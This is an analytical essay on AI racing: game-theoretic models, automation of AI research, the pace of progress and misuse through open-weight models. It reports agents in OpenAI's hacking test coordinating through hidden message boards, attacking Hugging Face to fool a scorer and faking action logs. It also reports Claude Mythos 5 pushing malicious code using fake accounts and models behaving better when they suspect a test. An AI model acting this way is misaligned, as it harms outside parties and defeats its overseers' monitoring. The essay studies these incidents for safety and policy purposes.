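*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion about superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. In its model, two states each choose to race or to pause. There is a 15% chance of catastrophe if a racing state builds superintelligence first, and none if a pausing state does. Pausing slows a state down, but when the two are equally capable and there is little uncertainty about what building superintelligence takes, a state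 that pauses while the other races still has an 18% chance of building it first.

Suppose a safe win is worth 1, a safe loss 0 and a catastrophe −C. If the other state pauses, pausing is better when C exceeds about 1.6. If the other state races, pausing is better only when C exceeds about 8.9. Between those values, each state would pause if it trusted the other to pause and race if it did not. In that range, a treaty with good verification could be enough to get both states to pause. Below 1.6, the treaty would also have to punish cheating.

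Catastrophe is shared in this model too, but it does not cancel out of a state's decision, because that decision changes how likely catastrophe is. Pausing lowers the risk even against a racing rival, since the pausing state might still win, and would then win safely. As the uncertainty in the model falls to zero, a state that pauses against an equally capable racer becomes certain to lose, so pausing loses this benefit. The upper threshold then rises without limit, and the model gives Tan's result.

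Halving the winner's advantage lowers the two thresholds to about 0.3 and 3.9.

The weakest assumption is that a state that pauses and then wins does so without risk. A pause would not eliminate the risk if nobody worked out how to control superintelligence during it. It is also unknown what value of C American and Chinese leaders have in mind. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, open letters and new safety institutes as signs that governments are taking the danger more seriously, but this evidence is indirect at best.

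### How much of the haste comes from the prize

Customers can switch to a later and better model, so AI companies are not in a strict winner-takes-all contest. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, shows that a contest that is much less winner-takes-all is enough to produce a dangerous race. In the paper's main scenario, a lab that arrives a year before a rival has only 2.5 times the rival's odds of winning the commercial prize.

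Gan models three labs during a "takeoff period", which starts when AI automates machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every domain. Labs learn more about safety over time, so a slower lab is better prepared when it reaches each level of capability. Each lab weighs that benefit against the drawbacks of delay.

The labs go too fast for two reasons. Each lab counts only a third of the danger its speed adds, because the rest falls on the other two labs' stakes. Each also hopes to beat the others to the prize, although some lab will win it however fast they all go. Gan measures the combined effect as a hurdle, which is how much one more month of delay must reduce the hazard for a lab to accept it. (Hazard is close to probability when the risk is small.) The hurdle is 0.25% for a rule that binds all three labs and 8.3% for a racing lab. Of the difference, 0.5%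 arises because the danger is shared and 7.5% because of the contest.

Racing labs finish the period in 18 months, while labs under the common rule take 69. The chance of catastrophe is 75% in the race, a figure Gan takes from a forecasting scenario, and 6% under the rule. If labs did not compete but still ignored part of the danger, they would take 55 months and run a 12% risk. If they competed for the prize but counted all the danger from their own research, the risk would be 33%. The contest therefore accounts for nearly all of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule if it is removed first, but less than half if it is removed after labs start counting all the danger. Averaged over both orders, its share is 65%. If the assumed risk at full speed is 25%, that share falls to 44%.

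Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race this fast, so these numbers are not evidence that real labs do. The results about remedies are more useful. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, the other two slow only part of the way, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. If every lab raises the share of its computing power devoted to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only to 54%, because the labs feel safer and put more into speed. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It covers audits and internal controls but sets no limit on speed.

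Gan also finds that labs would slow down as if they had coordinated if each published its capability research immediately, because none could then get ahead. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and their research also reaches foreign rivals, so the effect would be weaker. Still, this is a case where spreading AI knowledge reduces the pressure to race.

These results depend on labs learning about safety over time. Without that learning in the model, delay only prolongs the danger, and labs would not slow down whether they were racing or following the common rule.

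### Handing AI research to AI

A developer in a hurry can also save time by giving AI systems work that its staff used to do, including checking AI systems. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026), a report from the safety organization Apollo Research, describes how far this has gone.

The incentive to remove people from the work grows as more of it is automated. Suppose AI does its part of a research project ten times as fast as people would. If people still do 20% of the work, the whole project runs 3.6 times as fast as it would without AI. If they do 10%, it runs 5.3 times as fast, and if they do none, ten times. Removing people from the last tenth of the work therefore adds far more speed than removing them from the tenth before it, and the last tenth probably includes review and approval. Anthropic reports that its AI spends about 80% of the time in its working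 sessions waiting for a human.

AI now writes more than 90% of the code that Anthropic adds to its codebase. In August 2026, AI led, rather than assisted with, 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still set the overall direction and decide whether to train or release a model, but the leading companies expect to be able to remove people from the process entirely in 2027 or 2028.

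Human review of AI activity has already become rare. Anthropic's automated monitors flag one or two of every thousand transcripts, or about 100,000 a week. People read about 50 of those, which is at most about one in a million of all transcripts.

Oversight can still be good when humans do only a small share of it, because an automated monitor can read everything and might catch things that a tired engineer would miss. But developers cannot fully check the monitors or the models being monitored. According to Pistillo and colleagues, standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish a company's production models from models that researchers had deliberately trained to be misaligned.

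A misaligned system that did this research could tamper with its successor's training data, or with the tests meant to catch misalignment. The successor would then be misaligned too, and more capable. Pistillo and colleagues call this a "misalignment cycle" and present it as a hypothetical danger. The cycle could start before AI does all of the research, because a system needs only enough access to influence the next one.

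Even a company with no rivals would hand research over to AI agents, because they are cheaper than researchers. Racing adds to the risk when it leads the company to drop checks it would have kept if it had felt able to wait. This effect could be large, because AI companies expect that an early lead could become permanent once models help build their successors. Whether or not they are right, their reason to believe this is strongest just when they are deciding how much human review to give up.

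Racing also leaves researchers less time to study each level of capability before the next one replaces it. If racing doubles the pace of development, they have half as long, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) point out in *Against racing to AGI*. Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced models, both to study and to use as assistants. This is a good reason to want better models, but it only weakly supports replacing them quickly.

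### The pace in 2026

The best public evidence on pace comes from OpenAI. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by the company's chief scientist, gives its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, after the first and largest stage of training. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists the main figures as about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. OpenAI thinks a similar surge of advances in pretraining itself is conceivable as soon as 2027.

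In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analyzed the pretraining loss of 13 models for METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. An improvement as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 would take more than three and a half years at the old rate and about six months at the new one.

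If AI systems are already doing enough research to cause this fall, handing research over to them is already speeding up progress, and each further step will make the next one more tempting. But gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the forum LessWrong, suggests a more mundane explanation. OpenAI may have failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary human research at once and caught up on computing power. This would produce a steep fall that could not continue for long. gw does not claim to know whether this explanation is right, but argues that METR should have considered it.

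There is similar doubt about whether AI coding agents caused Anthropic's recent acceleration, as many people believe. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread of comments, notes that progress on a general capability index roughly doubled in speed once at OpenAI, in 2024, and once at Anthropic, in late 2025. OpenAI's acceleration came before coding agents were good enough to help much. Both companies may simply have adopted large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) at different times.

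Loss is also an incomplete measure of what a model can do. According to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad capability indexes show no break matching the one in OpenAI's loss trend. METR tentatively suggests that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

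One important input to capability improved much faster at one company in 2026, but it is not yet clear that AI research assistants were the reason. The record is better evidence that progress was fast than that racing caused it, since a company with no rivals might also have fixed its pretraining.

Pachocki published the figures even though they help competitors, hoping that developers could use them to agree on common limits. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) thanked the company for publishing them despite the real competitive disadvantage. Two weeks later, Anthropic's chief science officer released his company's curve too, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, this kind of openness reduces the danger between moderately hostile teams that already know their own strength.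 Between bitter enemies, it does not reduce the danger and can increase it. Whether publishing the curves was wise therefore depends on what else the companies do to build trust.

### Whether a secure lead makes caution affordable

Someone who accepts all of this could still favor racing, because a country far enough ahead can slow down and be careful. The models support this argument. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, when every team knows all the teams' capabilities, the leader chooses a safety level equal to its lead divided by enmity. With enmity at 1, a team with a lead of 0.3 chooses a safety level of 0.3, and a team with a lead of 1 chooses complete safety, because a rival could not catch up even by dropping every precaution. But with two teams and µ = 2, only a quarter of races produce a lead that large.

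The model by Roussel and colleagues leads to a similar result. Suppose the leading state would win 88% of the time if both raced, and a catastrophe is twice as bad as a safe win is good. The leader then does best to pause whatever its rival does, and the rival does best to race. The chance of catastrophe is about 6%, compared with 15% if both race. The remaining 6% comes from the chance that the rival overtakes the leader.

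Tan agrees that a leader can be cautious without losing its lead if monitoring reliably shows that its rival is far behind. But if the rival learns from the same monitoring that it is about to lose everything, it may deploy an unsafe system as a last resort.

Keeping the lead is the greater difficulty. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a slightly better model would probably not let one country dominate another, so the lead would have to be large. A rival can shrink it by stealing the model's weights, training its own model on the leader's outputs (distillation), or sabotaging or even bombing the leader's data centers. AI companies are nowhere near secure enough to stop a determined state from stealing weights.

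A country also has to race to get the lead. Suppose that building a 12-month lead adds 4 percentage points of risk, and that each month the leader then spends on safety removes half a point. Spending all 12 months on safety removes 6 points, so risk falls by 2 points overall. If theft cuts the lead to four months, the leader can remove only 2 points, and risk rises by 2 points overall. The result is the same if nothing is stolen but the leader spends eight of the 12 months extending its lead. The argument for a safe lead therefore depends on the leader being able to protect its lead and willing to spend it on safety.

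Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum conclude that racing is not in a country's own interest. They start from the usual case for racing, in which a country gets a payoff of 3 if neither side races, 4 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival races, so racing is better whatever the rival does. They then lower the payoff when both race from 2 to 1, because a race makes several kinds of catastrophe more likely, and the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because coming first may not bring domination.

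With these changes, racing is still weakly dominant, though they say it is no longer the dominant strategy. If its rival holds back, a country now gets 3 whether it races or not, but if its rival races, it still gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never does worse than holding back and sometimes does better, so the payoffs alone give a country no reason to hold back.

The case also depends on a country's restraint making its rival less likely to race. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the country does. Racing is then worth 1, and holding back is worth more than 1 if it reduces the chance that the rival races to less than two-thirds. The exact fraction means little, because the payoffs only rank the outcomes, but the calculation shows that an adviser has to estimate how much the rival's decision depends on the country's.

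Whether the United States and China race to AGI may depend a good deal on what the United States does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued in 2025 that the two countries were not yet racing, pointing to modest government investment and the many leading models with open weights. If the Chinese government is still not racing, an American sprint could prompt it to start. It is harder to argue that the companies are not racing, since they compete with each other inside the United States whatever Beijing does. In Gan's model, a single lab that slows down on its own reduces risk by about a quarter as much as a rule binding every lab would.

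## Evidence on loss of control at leading developers

During two hacking tests in July 2026, AI agents acted against outside companies and people without being told to. One test was at OpenAI and the other was at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. The theoretical models of racing predict that haste makes such failures more likely, and both incidents left enough evidence to look for signs of haste.

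### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack using ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a program through a particular weakness and retrieve hidden data as proof. Tens of thousands of agents worked on the tasks, and OpenAI intended to isolate each agent from the others and from the internet.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 AI agents found a way to leave each other messages. Two investigators from METR and one from the safety organization Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI. The investigators found that the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and July 13, and that about 700 agents had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

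Most of the activity came from a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and that only a few of its staff used. In its technical report, OpenAI describes it as similar in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which played a smaller part. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent and to work with other agents.

OpenAI had deliberately reduced the models' safeguards, because a model that refuses to hack reveals little about its hacking ability. The agents ran without the filters that block dangerous hacking requests and without the second model that reviews risky actions in OpenAI's coding product. The company also had monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble, but it did not run them on these tests, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

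The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, took credentials, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of other private data. They also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI reports no effect on its customers or products. The full extent of the harm is less certain because other OpenAI agents may have been active elsewhere. *Rogue Agents Investigation* (Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues, 2026) examined reports of such activity between March and September and could not rule out from public data that agents had reached sensitive information.

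The agents were trying to pass the test. Of its 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and some of those may be impossible. They made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Within hours, agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without doing it. But they believed that an automated scorer would check how they had got the answer, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how to fool it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the attack did not help them pass.

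Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task. One described it as "arguably unauthorized" but still favored going ahead. A few others refused to take part. METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours before the attack began, and over 90% quickly joined in. Some ran experiments that might help the others, giving up their own chance of passing.

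About 7% of the transcripts METR examined contained faked records of an agent's actions. The fakes METR noticed were small trials, and the agents' written reasoning showed them trying to deceive the scorer, not people. However, the investigators had to rely on error-prone AI tools for much of the analysis, and a more skillful fake would have been harder to find.

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents before they reached Hugging Face.

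| Date in 2026 | What happened at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Late May | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board and noticed forbidden internet access |
| June 27 | A security alert led staff to the hacking test, and they advised that it did not need to stop |
| July 5 | Staff found that agents had taken over a shared software service, and shut it down |
| July 7 | Hacking tests resumed |
| July 11–13 | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
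| July 17 | OpenAI, still unaware of its role, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data |
| July 20 | OpenAI connected the breach to its own agents |

The repairs in early July wiped the message board, although the people leading the response did not know that it existed. Agents had built a new one by July 8. On July 25, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model. OpenAI had lost control of the agents for long enough that another company suffered a break-in, but it could still shut them down once it understood what they were doing.

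### The UK institute's test of Claude Mythos 5

In a test by AISI (2026), Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The project did not accept the code, and AISI found no real-world harm.

Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports that AISI reviewed 122 runs of the same hacking challenge across several models, and that in ten of them an agent took unauthorized action against real people or organizations. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorized actions, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took such action in nine of its 43 runs, or 21%. If those 43 runs are among the 122, the other models did so in one of their 79 runs.

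These rates do not apply to ordinary use, because AISI had deliberately turned on internet access and turned off the developers' safeguards against hacking. AISI accepts that its own choices partly enabled the behavior.

A model that mistakes real people for part of a simulation might attack them without intending harm. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined this explanation by recreating the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In one variation, AISI told the model that the target was a real person with no part in the test, and the rate of attacks did not fall.

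Models from other companies showed similar problems, though less prominently. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators treat bad behavior as important evidence of misalignment even when a model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

The simulation excuse is more plausible in four other incidents, in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to outside systems. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts that found no other case as serious.

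Newer Claude models attacked less often when AISI replayed its test, but they more often said they were being tested. Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models suspecting a test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

The same doubt applies to Anthropic's November 2026 assessment of Mythos 5.2, in which the company rated the risk of unsafe high-stakes behavior as low (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). In a deliberately weakened test environment, the model used files or credentials from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. But it also voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models did, which Anthropic says makes its behavior in real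 use harder to predict.

AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment test. The low rating may well be right, but good behavior is weak evidence for it when the model thinks it may be in a test.

### Dangerous misalignment or poor security

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks the Hugging Face incident is a reason to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he grants that nobody was hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he is concerned that a more capable group of agents with the same misalignment could have caused a catastrophe. In September, he worried that within six to 12 months such a group could take over computers across the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

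Amodei's other reason is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer of 2026. He attributes this mainly to AI helping to build its successors, though the dispute over OpenAI's pretraining record shows that this explanation is not settled. He wants companies to take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators to confirm that they have, but he does not want to halt training.

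Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers would have learned little from models too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world. Today's models do show these problems. He believes an extra year or two of alignment research before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

This argument holds only if alignment improves too slowly to offset the growth in capability. Suppose future agents can do 100 times as much damage per incident. Incidents would then have to become 100 times rarer to keep expected damage level. If they became only 13 times rarer, roughly the improvement from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2 in the weakened test environment, expected damage would still rise almost eightfold.

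A reduction that large may be possible. After the incident, OpenAI found that the instructions and software around its public ChatGPT product could make a model over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym. But the result comes from one benchmark, and a more capable model might find ways around those protections.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), the computer scientists who wrote the AI as Normal Technology essay, regard the incidents as mainly a security problem. They think known methods of AI control would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face. These methods are security measures that limit what an agent can do even if it is misaligned. They also think an additional dollar is likely to do more good if spent on control than on alignment.

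Kapoor and Narayanan do not think control is a solved problem. They think companies would have to pay for research into better methods, turn existing research into usable tools, and change how they are organized so that staff use those tools. They also want companies to be liable for what their agents do.

Liability would give a company more reason to monitor its agents. Suppose a monitoring system costs $1 million a year and prevents a 10% annual chance of agents doing $50 million of damage to other companies. The system prevents an expected $5 million of damage a year, but a company that is not liable saves $1 million by not running it. If the company is liable, running the system is cheaper than paying the expected damages. This incentive is weaker for the disasters that worry Amodei, because no company can pay more than it owns.

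In the original essay, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that people could keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They now concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, as opposed to widespread use. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve in particular fields such as hacking.

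They still maintain that dangerous behavior becomes visible before it can do serious harm. The rogue agents attracted wide publicity while they were still bad at hiding their traces. One of the three investigators is less reassured, and in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* calls the incident a major warning shot that might be the last. The response in this case was also slow, even though the behavior was visible. Hugging Face disclosed the breach four days before OpenAI realized that its own agents were responsible.

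Kapoor and Narayanan have the better explanation of what went wrong in July. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert is only useful if people act on it, and staff who investigated the June 27 alert let the test continue. Kapoor and Narayanan want to fix this kind of organizational failure.

Amodei's argument is about the next few years, so better security in July would not have refuted it. Even good controls could fail against agents that are much more capable and no better aligned. Kapoor and Narayanan see standards for how companies govern themselves as a key way to control the pace of frontier AI development, so the two sides agree on more than their descriptions of the incident suggest.

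### Whether competition was the cause

These incidents arose in tests, not in customers' use of the models, and the model that contributed most to the attack on Hugging Face was never released, so diffusion did not cause them. This supports the mapping's assumption that control can fail at the frontier before wide access matters. But none of the incidents was a catastrophe, so they do not directly show how much racing changes the chance of one (c_R).

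It is harder to tell whether competition contributed. Good evidence would include a check that a company skipped to save time, a test schedule set around a rival's expected release, or an account from an insider who saw competitive pressure affect a decision.

There is plenty of evidence that checks were missing. OpenAI did not run its monitors on the tests, and resumed hacking tests two days after finding that agents had taken over an internal service. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that the company missed or did not act on. Haste could explain all of this, but so could overconfidence or poor communication between teams.

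A missing check is weak evidence that competitive pressure was to blame. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a company leaves its monitors off 60% of the time when it is under pressure from rivals and 40% of the time when it is not. Someone who thought there was a 50% chance that the company was under pressure should raise that to only 60% after learning that the monitors were off. An internal message refusing to run the monitors because a rival was about to release a model would be far stronger evidence.

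Anthropic later released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) for testing. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company had never before released a model without this step. Anthropic may have been in a hurry, and it may also have doubted AISI's test environment, which had just allowed Mythos 5 to act against real people. The decision came after the July incidents, so it cannot have caused them.

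No known deadline explains OpenAI's decisions. OpenAI did not intend to release the research model, so there was no launch date to meet. The company may still have wanted results quickly, to improve later models or to decide which safeguards GPT-5.6 Sol needed.

The testimony so far is about the industry in general. Amodei wrote in September that a commercial race to the bottom can make AI's risks more acute, and he calls that kind of competition "very real" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He knows the industry well, but he runs one of OpenAI's main rivals and was not describing what happened inside OpenAI in July.

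Many employees are worried too. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) mentions Jacob Coxon, who publicly resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. In November 2026, Axios reported that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies had found models hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

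OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, and that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The employees' fears are evidence that the models are dangerous, but much weaker evidence that competition is the cause, since staff at a company with no rivals could have the same fears.

AISI's test is evidence that competition is not the only cause of such failures. The institute has no product to sell and is not trying to build the best model, yet it also let agents with reduced safeguards reach outsiders. Evidently, evaluators in less of a hurry can also make serious mistakes when testing capable agents. OpenAI's response suggests that a company in a race can slow down when it has a strong enough reason. OpenAI paused some training and kept its largest planned run of frontier reinforcement learning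 on hold, at what it called "significant cost and delays".

Competition could still have affected how the models behaved. OpenAI found that the research model tried to probe and exploit the surrounding systems more often as one of its training runs progressed, and that some of these attempts earned rewards. The company says the scale of its training makes it difficult to ensure that every task can be solved as intended. With more time, a developer might have fixed more of the broken tasks before its models learned to cheat on them. Racing could plausibly cause misalignment in this way, but nobody has shown that OpenAI left tasks broken because of competition.

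The investigation could not answer this question because METR's agreement with OpenAI excluded how the behavior arose in training, how well the safeguards worked and how the company responded. OpenAI is still reviewing its own response process. Forlini (2026) adds in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report omitted the specific prompt the company had given the agents.

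METR called for deeper investigations of such incidents on July 28, the day before it reached its agreement with OpenAI. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes proposals to search training data for similar behavior and to remove parts of the data to see which parts produce it. Such experiments could identify the training that taught the agents to cheat. Investigators would also need internal schedules, budgets and messages to show that competition was the reason OpenAI used that training or left its monitors off.

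Until such evidence appears, the incidents justify raising the estimated chance that developers lose control of their agents more than the estimate of how much racing adds to that chance. Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators employee-like access could help estimate the two separately, if those evaluators can see both whether and why a company skips a check. Anthropic has begun working with such evaluators.

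## Ways that racing raises misuse risk

Racing can raise misuse risk, although under the mapping it has little effect because a few developers hold the newest systems and restrict access to them. That description is roughly true on the day a leading developer finds that its model can break into a well-defended network, but other developers reach the same level some months later, and some of them publish their weights. Restricting access also doesn't prevent misuse by the people who control the system, and a developer in a hurry may restrict access badly.

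### How capabilities spread from the leaders

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why the same technical progress helps both leaders and followers. In their model, a system's performance p depends on i, the money its developer spends on computing power for training:

p = f(i)

The function f improves over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms need fewer operations. Training a model to classify images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

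These improvements let more developers afford any given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. They also let a developer with a fixed budget reach a higher level, which is the performance effect. The biggest spenders therefore tend to discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, while smaller developers are still catching up.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cost of a given level of performance falls by two-thirds every year. A large lab spends $1 billion on a model that can carry out attacks no earlier model could. Just over two years later, a startup can build an equally good model for $100 million. By then, another $1 billion buys the lab a model that would have cost about $10 billion at the start, so the startup has matched only the lab's earlier model.

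Racing can lengthen or shorten this delay. If a race makes the lab triple its budget, the lab gets each capability a year earlier but the startup gets it no sooner, so defenders have an extra year to prepare. If a race instead speeds up research so that costs fall by two-thirds every six months, and the startup also learns the new methods, the delay halves to about a year.

Pilz and colleagues note that the largest developers have increased their spending faster than others and keep some of their methods private. Both practices lengthen the delay before followers catch up. But a follower can avoid much of the expense by downloading the leader's weights, stealing them or training on the leader's outputs.

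Further progress by the leaders also does not reduce the capabilities of attackers who already have a good enough model, such as criminals who exploit old, known weaknesses.

### The current lag

For misuse, the lag of open-weight models matters most, because their users can remove the safeguards. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this lag by counting the days from when a publicly available closed model first scored at least as well on a broad capability index to when the open model's weights became public. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, 2026. By December 3 it was 93 days behind, because the lag grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

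Other researchers get longer lags, especially for hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes tests of GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as closed models released four months earlier. On a simulated company network, where an attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer such networks than short tasks. None of the networks had people defending them.

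Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, found that open-weight models lag by an average of four months on its general index. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, by Epoch analyst Barry, estimated the lag for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, compared those with public questions to those with private ones.

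| What the tests cover | Lag of the best open-weight models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, November 2026 | About 2 months at release | Raschka |
| General capability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.2 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Hacking, GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |
| Various skills, public questions | 4 to 6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
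| Various skills, private questions | 8 to 10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The private tests probably better measure what a model can do on an unfamiliar problem, because a developer can train on public questions, deliberately or by accident. A model that is two months behind on a general index could therefore be much further behind in the skill an attacker needs.

All these figures measure the lag from the day a closed model became available. Raschka points out that labs may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. If so, the true lag is longer, but the extra months help defenders only if the lab tells them what is coming or lets them use the model.

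Lower running costs also let attackers make more attempts. At advertised prices, an attempt at one of AISI's simulated network attacks cost about $85 with the comparable Claude models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model got less far. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek V4-Pro for the price of one with the Claude models.

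Faster progress at the frontier has not clearly lengthened the lag. Raschka's figure for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's 2024 open-weight model, was 71 days at release, close to the figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro more than two years later. The gap AISI measured in hacking shrank from six to ten months in 2025 to four to seven months in mid-2026. Open-weight developers have sped up along with the leaders, possibly in part because of distillation.

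### The dispute over distillation

To distill a stronger model, a developer sends it a very large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. This takes much less computing power than developing the same abilities from scratch. In a July 2026 statement published by Anthropic, Dario Amodei says "industrial-scale" distillation lets China build much better models than its chip supply would ordinarily allow. He thinks it can bring Chinese models to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with or past it.

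The quality of distilled copies is disputed. A White House memorandum of April 23, 2026 stated that distilled models do not match the full performance of the original and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied the next day in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this had been true a few months earlier but was no longer consistently true, giving the hacking ability of GLM-5.1 as his example.

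Tests of its successor, GLM-5.2, support part of the White House's view. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), GLM-5.2 could act as an agent about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, at roughly half the cost. In AISI's hacking tests, it matched the older Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. But a model a few months behind the original can still be far better than anything attackers had before, so the memorandum's point offers little reassurance about misuse.

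The dispute matters for racing because distillation ties followers' progress to the leader's. A leader that sped up would gain a longer lead if followers relied only on their own chips and research. But if followers learn from the leader's outputs, the leader's progress speeds up theirs too, and misuse of their models is partly a result of the leader's haste.

Keeping a model away from the public may not be enough to prevent this. In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which could build complete cyberattacks on its own, and gave access only to selected partners. By early September, Z.ai had published the weights of GLM-5.3. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026), a report by Anthropic staff, describes that model as also having strong capabilities of this kind. Z.ai would have found it hard to distill Mythos Preview without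 access to it, so it may have relied on its own research or distilled GPT-5.5, which OpenAI had released in April and which AISI says made a similar jump in hacking ability.

### The adaptation buffer

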